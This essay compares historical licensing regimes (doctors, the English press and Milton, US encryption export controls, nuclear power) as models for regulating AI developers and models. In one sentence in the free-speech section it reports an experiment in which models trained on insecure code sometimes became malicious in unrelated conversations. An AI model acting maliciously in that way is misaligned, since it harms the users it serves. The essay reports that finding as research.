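Friedman allowed for one exception. He wrote that if a doctor harms only his own patient, that is a matter between the two of them. But an incompetent doctor might also start an epidemic, and Friedman thought it conceivable that everyone would then agree to restrict practice to the competent. He did not think this described much of medicine. However, people usually argue for licensing frontier AI developers on the same grounds, harm to third parties, so someone could accept nearly all of Friedman's chapter and still want to license AI.

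### Licensing AI developers as individuals

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) makes the fullest proposal to treat AI developers like doctors. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would train to a common standard, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules, and tribunals of fellow professionals could end their careers for malpractice. Sharma opens with the AI tools built to diagnose and treat COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds of them within months, some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools and judged none fit for use on patients, but hospitals were already using some of them.

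Sharma argues that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI design in detail and that lawsuits against technology companies mostly fail, whereas engineers are present when the mistakes are made. A licence would also strengthen engineers' position against their employer. Today a company can overrule or replace an engineer who objects to a rushed release. If every qualified replacement would risk their career by agreeing to that release, the company would have to listen. This works only if the law bans unlicensed development. Under a voluntary certificate like that of 1858, the company could hire someone without one, and even under a ban it might move the work abroad.

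The comparison with medicine is weakest on whom the professional serves. A doctor must put the patient's interests first, even when the hospital would prefer otherwise, and many disciplinary cases begin with a patient's complaint. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, takes up the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's point that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Their work may affect millions of people, who may want incompatible things and may never learn that the developer exists. Developers take instructions from an employer with duties to shareholders. Responsibility is also harder to assign in AI, because a failure can rarely be traced to one person, whereas a hospital usually knows who performed an operation.

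Other professions are licensed even though their members have no patients. A structural engineer owes a duty to everyone who will ever use a building, and the law makes that duty manageable by requiring a named engineer to sign the drawings. A developer could likewise have a named person sign the safety case for a model. But nobody can yet check the safety of a large AI model the way an engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold, so the signature would show who was to blame without giving much assurance that the model was safe.

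The United States has already tried to license software engineers. Texas began in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society for computer scientists, opposed the idea as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. State engineering boards use exams set by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), and supporters of licensing later persuaded it to create one for software. Ten state boards had written in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NCEES first offered the exam in 2013. By early 2018 it had held five sittings for 81 candidates, and only 19 people had registered for the next. Under its rules, NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. NCEES announced that its board had voted in February 2018 to end the software exam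 after April 2019.

Hardly anyone needed to pass the software licensing exam. Hadley attributes the exam's failure to wide exemptions even in Texas, weak enforcement and little interest in other states. In practice the software licence was an optional certificate that employers evidently valued little. This history shows how a licence fails when people can work without it, but it is weaker evidence about a compulsory licence, which would not lack candidates.

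The objection that licensing is premature is harder to answer. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has considered holding software engineers to a professional standard in malpractice suits, but he doubts that this would work for AI engineers, whose field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because a profession would force its members to develop them. Medical history offers her only limited support. The College of Physicians had an examination and disciplinary powers for well over a century, and in that time surgeons, who learned from experience and took up new remedies sooner, often did as well as physicians or better. The midwives' licence came after doctors had learned how infection spreads. An AI licence introduced before comparable knowledge exists would risk testing applicants on whatever senior people in the field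 happened to believe.

An oath would be less burdensome than a licence. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) calls for one. But in an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, described by Hadley, reading the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics made no difference to how students and professional developers responded to eleven ethical dilemmas from software work. Frederick's physicians had to pass an examination and work for a year under supervision as well as swear an oath.

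Mittelstadt's suggestion is narrower than Sharma's. He would license or certify developers who build high-risk tools or work for the public sector, such as those who develop facial recognition for the police. An examiner could at least specify what such a developer should know, such as how to measure a system's error rate for different groups of people. For a frontier model, the most dangerous decisions may be whether to train it and whether to release it. A licence only for engineers would not cover the executives who usually make those decisions.

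## Licensing publication: the English press and encryption software

A licence to publish controls what someone may tell the public, whereas a medical licence controls what someone may do to a patient. From 1538 to 1695, with some gaps, English law required a licence for most printed books. Until 2000, the United States required one for sending abroad strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Complaints from business weakened both regimes at least as much as free-speech arguments did.

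### Licensers and searchers

The 1557 royal charter of the Company of Stationers, the London guild of printers and booksellers, largely confined printing to the guild's members and let them search for illegal presses. This gave the members a monopoly and provided the Crown with searchers who knew the trade. Clergymen read most of the books submitted for approval. According to Jebb's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* (1918), chaplains to the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London examined each book. The publisher of an approved book then paid sixpence to enter it in the Company's register, which gave him the sole right to print it. In 1632 one chaplain certified that he had read 227 printed pages and about 17 manuscript pages of a treatise by Lord Herbert of Cherbury and had found nothing in them contrary to morals or the faith.

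In 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced this system, and unlicensed pamphlets multiplied. Parliament restored licensing in June 1643 with an order reprinted as British History Online's *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* (1911). Every book again needed a licence and an entry in the Stationers' register. Parliament now chose the readers, and British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* (1911) lists twelve for divinity alone. Officers of the Company and of Parliament could search wherever they thought fit, break down doors and wreck any illegal press. They could also arrest authors and printers, who stayed in custody until they had paid the searchers for their trouble. The Stationers had an interest in enforcement partly because, according to the order, illegal printers had been pirating the Company's most profitable titles,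 especially those of members who informed on them.

After the monarchy returned, the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* divided the job of approving texts for publication by subject. Senior judges licensed law books, the Secretaries of State licensed history and politics, and the Earl Marshal licensed heraldry. The archbishop and the bishop of London, or their appointees, licensed nearly everything else, including medicine and philosophy. The licenser kept a copy of the manuscript so that nobody could change the text after approval.

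The Act also regulated printers and their presses. It required the number of master printers to fall to twenty as existing masters died. Each could have two presses, or three if he had led the Company. England would then have had a little over forty presses, apart from those of the king's printers, the universities and the city of York. Each master had to give a bond of £300 that he would print only licensed books. Carpenters and smiths had to notify the Company before they made a press or its ironwork. Masters had to hire printers who were out of work, because Parliament blamed unemployment for much of the secret printing. A first offence barred a printer from the trade for three years and a second barred him for life, and the courts could add fines, prison or a whipping.

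### Milton's arguments

John Milton published *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet in the form of a speech to Parliament, without a licence in November 1644. He accepted that the state should punish harmful books and wanted it to "do sharpest justice on them as malefactors" (extract in First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*), but he objected to judging a book before it was published.

In Jebb's account, Milton first argued from history that Athens and Rome had suppressed only blasphemous and libellous writing, and that licensing before publication came from the Council of Trent and the Inquisition. That origin would have embarrassed a Protestant Parliament, but this is his weakest argument, and he anticipated the obvious reply that a good device can have a bad inventor.

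He then argued that people need to encounter bad ideas, because good and evil grow up mixed together and readers learn to recognise truth partly by examining error. In his view, virtue that has never faced temptation is merely blank. Suppressing bad books, he argued, would deprive wise readers of what they can learn from them without making fools any wiser.

Milton also thought the licensing order would fail. He argued that a government trying to protect morals by controlling books would have to control music and conversation too. Forbidden books were already circulating, and sects had spread before they had any books. *Areopagitica* calls the matter of sin "a huge heap increasing under the very act of diminishing". Milton expected that nobody learned enough to be a good licenser would put up with the drudgery, so the job would go to people who were ignorant, overbearing or corrupt.

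Finally, Milton argued that licensing itself did harm. Scholars would have to submit years of work to a hasty reading by someone who might know less. An author who wanted to make an improvement after getting his licence would need another. Twenty licensers could not judge the intelligence of a whole nation, and the order insulted ordinary people by assuming that a pamphlet could unsettle them. Established opinions would go stale because nobody could challenge them, and new truths would go undiscovered. Milton had met Galileo in Italy, when Galileo was a prisoner of the Inquisition.

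Milton preferred a 1642 order that had required each book only to name its printer, and if possible its author, so that the courts knew whom to punish. He hinted that booksellers who wanted a monopoly had persuaded Parliament to replace it. He did not think every doctrine should be tolerated, and in 1651 he acted as licenser for a government newspaper.

Milton's argument about temptation is much stronger for opinions than for dangerous technical knowledge. Someone who reads a heresy can reject it and come away with better reasons for what he already believed. A working recipe for a pathogen is dangerous even if almost every reader rejects it, because one malicious reader can use it to do harm. Milton's practical objections apply more widely. His author with second thoughts is like an AI developer that keeps adjusting a model after release. Either every adjustment needs fresh approval, or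 the public ends up using a version the examiner never saw.

### Why the Act lapsed in 1695

Parliament kept licensing for another half century. The 1662 Act was meant to last two years, but Parliament renewed it repeatedly, with a lapse from 1679 to 1685. In February 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew it. The Lords put it back into the bill, and in April the Commons replied with eighteen reasons for refusing (British History Online, *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*).

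About two-thirds of the reasons concerned trade. The Stationers controlled most editions of the classical authors and charged extravagant prices for inaccurate texts. Imported books could rot at the docks because the Act set no deadline for inspecting them. Customs officers had to wait for an inspector before opening a packet of books, but they couldn't tell which packets held books without opening them. A smith who forged a piece of iron for a press could be fined £5 even if he didn't know what it was for. The Act exempted one printer, John Streater, from all its provisions, and the Commons could see no reason for it.

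Other reasons concerned liberty. The Act allowed officers to search any house by day or night, and it set no limit on licensers' fees. It also banned "offensive" books without defining them, so the Catholic James II could have used it against Protestant ones. But the Commons did not claim that licensing was wrong in itself. The first reason they listed was that the Act had failed in its purpose, since it set no penalty for seditious books beyond what the ordinary courts could already impose. The Crown had long had other ways to deal with such books. Primary Sources on Copyright records that the Secretaries of State often issued warrants to arrest the people who wrote or sold them.

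Many of the reasons came from John Locke, a friend of Edward Clarke, the MP who presented them. Locke did argue from principle. Free Speech History's *1695* quotes him asking why a man should not have "liberty to print whatever he would speak" and answer for it afterwards. But Deazley's *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* (2008) shows that he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

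This does not seem to have been a conversion to press freedom, since Clarke's own replacement bill would have kept licensing for books on religion, law and politics. The bill failed mainly because it did not protect the Stationers' property in their titles. Clarke and a colleague told Locke that the bishops joined in that complaint because they thought property "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". Deazley counts twelve attempts to regulate the press again over the next ten years, but only one, a measure against blasphemy, succeeded. Meanwhile newspapers multiplied until the government's press officer, Robert Stephens, could not keep track of them, which would have made a licensing system designed for some forty presses much harder to restart.

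### Prior restraint in American law

According to the Free Speech Center, the framers of the US Constitution knew the criticisms of English press licensing well and responded with the First Amendment. American courts are therefore much more suspicious of prior restraint (control before publication) than of punishment afterwards.

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's newspaper had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, and a judge used a state law against scandalous newspapers to shut it down. The Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four, leaving the officials free to sue for libel. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart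 wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people before a court could block it.

A licensing scheme for speech can be constitutional if it has the right procedure. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to go to court himself, with no assurance of a quick decision. The Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof, decide promptly, and either grant the licence or seek a court's ruling without delay. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike. The rules are looser for permits that do not depend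 on what people want to say, such as the one Chicago can require for any large event in a park.

### Encryption as a munition

For most of the twentieth century the main users of encryption were armies, spies and diplomats. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want other countries to acquire ciphers it couldn't break. The Arms Export Control Act let the president draw up a list of munitions that needed an export licence. The list included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality" (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Americans could use any cipher they liked at home, but the government treated posting an encryption program on the internet as exporting it.

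A developer who was unsure whether the list covered a program sent the State Department a description of how the program worked, and the department consulted the NSA. If the list covered it, the developer had to register as an arms exporter and apply for a licence. For mass-market software, officials readily approved only short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about a trillion. The 128-bit keys in the browser that Netscape sold to Americans had 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a Netscape message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations.

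The rule's distinction between print and disk made little sense, because anyone abroad could type in a printed program. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book of cipher programs without a licence, but not a disk containing the same programs.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and it classed Snuffle as a munition. He sued in 1995, arguing that he was not free to teach his own method, present it at conferences or post it online. A district judge found in his favour, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The court treated source code, the form in which people write programs, as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It held that the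 export rules failed the *Freedman* test because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, with no firm deadline and no real review by a court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his students. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code can do when it runs. The court sent his case back to the lower court without striking down the rules.

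The government had already given up most of its controls on encryption exports. In 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which allowed 56-bit exports if the maker promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Foreign customers had little reason to want products with key recovery. From January 2000 companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone publishing source code openly only had to email the government a copy or the web address, a requirement close to registration rather than licensing.

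Strong encryption was available abroad long before then. Philip Zimmermann's free program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in 1991, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. American companies were losing sales to them, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption to operate. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Bernstein's victory came four months before the White House announced that it would relax them, and may have hastened the change, but Junger's came too late to influence it. Neither case left a binding rule against export licences. The full appeals court withdrew the *Bernstein* decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first.

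The controls kept strong encryption out of much of the ordinary software sold abroad for most of the 1990s, which presumably made the NSA's work easier. They also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites use the old export-grade ciphers, which by then anyone could break cheaply.

### The free-speech objection to licensing AI

Mark and Scher apply these precedents to two policies: government approval before a developer trains or releases an AI model, and secrecy rules for AI research. They work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and consider both policies sound, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

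Mark and Scher find the obstacles much greater for research. An order forbidding researchers to publish would be a prior restraint like the one in *Near*, and the government would have to meet something like Stewart's standard. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded one district judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but it had plenty of evidence of what such bombs do. Mark and Scher know of no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

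Licensing the release of models would be more like licensing films, and they expect courts to uphold it if Congress includes the *Freedman* safeguards. One of those safeguards, that the government bears the burden of proof, is hard to reconcile with their proposal that developers make a safety case before release, as drug companies must. If a model counts as speech, officials who can't tell whether it is safe might have to allow its release.

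Much therefore depends on which parts of an AI system are speech. Mark and Scher think that training algorithms probably are, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. They think a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, probably are not. Weights are instructions to a machine, and people don't discuss the individual numbers. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They say the *Bernstein* appeals court declined to protect object code, but its opinion left that question open because Snuffle was source code.

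The argument that weights are functional objects is plausible, but the fact that people can't read them doesn't prove it. Nobody reads a digital recording number by number either, and the First Amendment still protects the song. Weights differ from a recording in that a recording reproduces something a musician chose to express, whereas weights contain no particular message until someone prompts the model. A developer could answer that other researchers learn from published weights by studying and modifying them, much as cryptographers learned from Snuffle.

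The text a model produces has a stronger claim to protection as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as the speech of the person using the model, and note that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. A federal judge was more cautious in an early case, which a Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, writing that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

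Even if outputs are speech, a licence could still be lawful. A rule that targets particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher find support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A rule that targets what software does, regardless of what it expresses, has to meet a less demanding test. Courts have upheld several such rules, including limits on code for making untraceable guns and a registration requirement for sellers of a program that told customers when to trade currency futures.

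Critics could reply that testing a model's behaviour affects what it says. Mark and Scher concede that training can have unexpected effects, and cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious in unrelated conversations. A safety requirement could likewise unintentionally shift a model's political slant. That seems a much stronger reason to keep the tests narrow and check for side effects than to have no tests.

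### Published weights

When a developer keeps a model on its own computers, an authority can withdraw the licence and have the model switched off. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train away its safeguards. The 1662 Act allowed officers to seize a printed edition from the bookshops, but there is no practical way to collect every copy of the weights.

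The history of encryption suggests that a national licence will fail once foreigners offer an equivalent. Chinese developers have published capable models, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and an American licence would not bind them. But a frontier model is harder to produce than a cipher. Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a student, and its source code fitted easily on paper. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a government can count and restrict, as Parliament tried to do with presses. A licence can therefore give a government some control over who trains a model, but not over who copies it afterwards.

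The US government briefly tried to license exports of AI model weights. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any whose weights were already public. It also exempted unpublished models no more capable than the best published one, so each stronger public release would have narrowed the rule's scope. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

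## Nuclear energy: licences for sites, operators and information

The United States has issued nuclear licences since 1946. A company needs permission for its uranium, site, reactor and control-room operators, and the law treats most knowledge of how to make a nuclear bomb as secret, no matter who works it out. These controls cover much more than those on encryption, most of which the United States gave up within a few years of ordinary businesses wanting the software.

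### From state monopoly to licensed industry

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians control of nearly everything to do with nuclear energy. The Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. It could lend some to laboratories and hospitals, but no applicant could receive enough for a weapon, and the Commission had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety rules. Anyone buying, selling or exporting natural uranium after it had been mined needed a licence, except for trivial quantities.

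Congress acknowledged in the Act that nobody yet knew how civilian nuclear energy would affect society. It therefore let the Commission license a civilian use only after the Commission had reported on the likely social and economic effects and Congress had had 90 days in session to respond. The Commission could revoke a licence at any time, and had to refuse or restrict any licence that might foster a monopoly.

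Private companies could not own a power reactor until Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. By then Britain and the Soviet Union were building power stations, and American manufacturers wanted to compete. The Act let companies build and run reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel, which could be made into a bomb, until 1964.

### Information that is secret from the start

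Physicists in America began withholding papers on nuclear fission before the government took an interest in secrecy. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard, a refugee from Hungary, started the effort in 1939 and at first failed to persuade the French. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on fission before journals could publish them. One paper they withheld showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a chain reaction can continue. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. This secrecy may well have slowed a dangerous programme, but it depended on a small group of people who mostly knew one another and feared the same enemy.

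Congress made secrecy compulsory in 1946. An early draft of the Act would have restricted technical information and left basic science free, but the drafters could not find a workable line between the two. The final version instead created a category, restricted data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Information that fits this definition is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official having to classify it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government file. Officials can only decide to release it. Under the 1946 Act, a person who disclosed restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

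The definition is broad enough to cover discoveries nobody has made yet, so people working from public sources may not realise they have arrived at a secret. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of the article was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

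In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publishing the article, a rare example of prior restraint. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from unproductive research. In the late 1930s, for example, French physicists had overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year. Warren also reasoned that a later court could restore the freedom of the press if he wrongly stopped the article, but that nobody could reverse a nuclear war if wrongly allowing it helped to cause one. His argument is weak because he said little about how likely such a war was, and a judge who considered only the size of the possible harm could justify suppressing almost anything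 about weapons.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government then abandoned the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own idea a secret. The lawsuit also created an attention hazard of the kind Bostrom described, because to win the injunction the government had to submit sworn statements from experts, including the physicist Hans Bethe, that the article described the essential design of the bomb.

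Publication does not seem to have helped many countries build a hydrogen bomb, evidently because most lacked something other than the idea. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, though many experts doubt it, and North Korea claimed to have done so in 2017.

### The licences of one power plant

The Vogtle plant in Georgia has two reactors from the 1980s and two from the 2020s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, licensed the two pairs in different ways.

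A plant needs a licence to hold nuclear fuel, and that licence can be limited to certain activities. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors* (2026) describes an application from Radiant Industries, a start-up that makes very small reactors. If the NRC grants it, Radiant could receive and store fresh fuel at a site in Tennessee and load it into blocks. Putting fuel into a reactor there and testing it would need a separate licence.

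Vogtle's first two reactors were licensed in two steps. The owner obtained construction permits in 1974, after a review of the preliminary design and of the site, including its exposure to earthquakes and floods. It then needed operating licences to start the reactors, which it got in 1987 and 1989. This gave the authority two chances to find a fault, but the second came after the owner had spent nearly all the money. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent more than 5 billion dollars and never ran it commercially, largely because the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

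Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which settles the design and the conditions of operation before construction starts. Vogtle's owner applied for one in 2008 to add two reactors and received it in 2012. Before loading fuel, it still had to complete a long list of inspections and tests to show that it had built what the NRC had approved.

Reactor operators also need individual licences. Candidates must pass a written exam and handle simulated emergencies in a replica of the control room. The licence lasts six years, covers only a particular plant, and in practice lapses if the holder fails the regular retests. An American medical licence is much less specific, since it legally allows a dermatologist to remove an appendix.

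The NRC also stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, at the plants. Each plant usually has two, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*. They can go almost anywhere on the site without notice, and the NRC moves them on after several years so that they don't become too friendly with the plant's staff. Other inspectors visit during the year to check, for example, whether the emergency pumps would start. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety. Some of the AI bills before Congress copy the use of resident inspectors.

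PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026) reports that the NRC can fine an operator up to 372,240 dollars per day for each violation of its licence conditions. The power to close a plant is a stronger threat, because a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at 50 dollars per megawatt-hour earns 1.2 million dollars a day. In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on shift, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

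### Compulsory insurance and a cap

In the 1950s insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and required them to buy insurance in return. Operators must carry as much liability cover as insurers will sell, which is now 500 million dollars per site. They paid an average of about 1.5 million dollars per site for this cover in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

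If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about 158 million dollars per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the pool, so the money available for one accident is

500 million + (95 × 158 million) ≈ 15.5 billion dollars

A 5% surcharge can increase the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims face much less argument about fault than usual. Congress has extended the scheme until 2065.

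No American accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers. The largest was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, for which insurers eventually paid about 71 million dollars, including living expenses for families who had left their homes. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has cost more than 90 billion dollars in damages. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at an American site would be 47.8 billion dollars.

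Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims are assured of prompt payment, which a lawsuit against a bankrupt company could not guarantee. Both are right. In Shavell's terms, the pool makes 16 billion dollars available for claims against a company that may own little besides one reactor, which leads the company to take more care. But the worst accidents could do more harm than that sum covers, so the licence has to supply the rest of the incentive.

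Sharing the cost also exposes every owner to the risk of an accident at the worst-run plant in the country. A company with ten reactors could owe about 1.7 billion dollars for an accident at another company's plant.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it. In 1956 the Commission's advisory committee on safety doubted there was enough information to show that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway and withheld the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring its reports on applications to be made public. Some of the fuel in Fermi 1 melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

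By 1972 some of the Commission's engineers were questioning whether the emergency cooling systems in the reactors it had licensed would work, and public hearings revealed that their managers had discounted their doubts. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. The NRC took over licensing and inspection, and a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over developing nuclear power.

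Japan did not separate its nuclear regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that self-inspections in Japan had overlooked safety problems.

An independent regulator can still defer too much to the companies it supervises. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner objected to the cost, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a metal lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that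 concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

### The operators' own inspectors

The accident at Three Mile Island began two days after Judge Warren's injunction. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling water. The same kind of valve had stuck at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but the operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning. They all held valid licences, but their training had concentrated on large, sudden failures and had not prepared them for a small leak that was hard to recognise.

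In December 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from rival companies. It grades the plant and reports the grade to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. Plants with good grades also pay less for insurance. The NRC requires every site to carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for cleaning up after an accident, which only the plant owners' mutual insurer sells, and that insurer bases its prices partly on the grades.

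In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that embarrassment in front of their peers influenced executives who had paid little attention to government inspectors. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which lets it be franker than the NRC but prevents the public from judging whether it is too lenient. Peach Bottom's managers, however, had ignored years of criticism from INPO before the NRC closed the plant. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer inspection seems to work best when a regulator also has the power to close the plant.

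### Safety, cost and delay

No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an accident at an American commercial reactor. The website Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity worldwide, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. These figures don't measure how much licensing contributed, because there is no unlicensed nuclear industry for comparison. The accident at Three Mile Island is better evidence of licensing's effect. About half of the fuel melted, but nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the containment building, a thick concrete shell that American licences required and Chernobyl lacked.

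The cost of this safety is harder to establish. Joe Dominguez, the head of Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, thinks regulatory delay has been the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Licensing did make some reactors more expensive. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its rules while dozens of plants were under construction, and builders had to tear out finished work. The first two reactors at Vogtle cost nearly $9 billion, against an early estimate of $660 million, though inflation and high interest rates account for much of the increase.

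Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined fifty years of American reactor construction costs and found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. The study does not rule out licensing as a cause, since some of the supervision existed to satisfy inspectors, but it suggests that a more lenient NRC would not have made reactors cheap.

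The fall in new orders began too early for Three Mile Island to have caused it. American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing became more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The licences of the 2010s are a better test of whether licensing prevented construction. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for fourteen reactors at eight sites under its rules of 1989. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a think tank's mistaken figure of only two approved plants. Companies finished only the two reactors at Vogtle. They abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about 9 billion dollars, and never started the other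 ten. Cheap natural gas had made those ten unattractive, and it also helped to close about a dozen reactors that were already licensed and running. At Vogtle the review took four years, but construction took more than eleven, and the cost more than doubled to over 30 billion dollars. Slow licensing discouraged some building, but it cannot be the main reason why companies that had licences did not build.

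### Faster licences since 2024

Congress tried to speed up licensing with the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024 and reduced the fees for reviewing new types of reactor. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further by directing the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, and to rewrite its rules by November 2026. POWER Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization* (2026) explains that limits on the fees the NRC can collect enforce these deadlines. Applicants used to pay by the hour, however long a review took. The NRC now loses money if a review is late, but not if it approves a bad design whose faults take years to appear.

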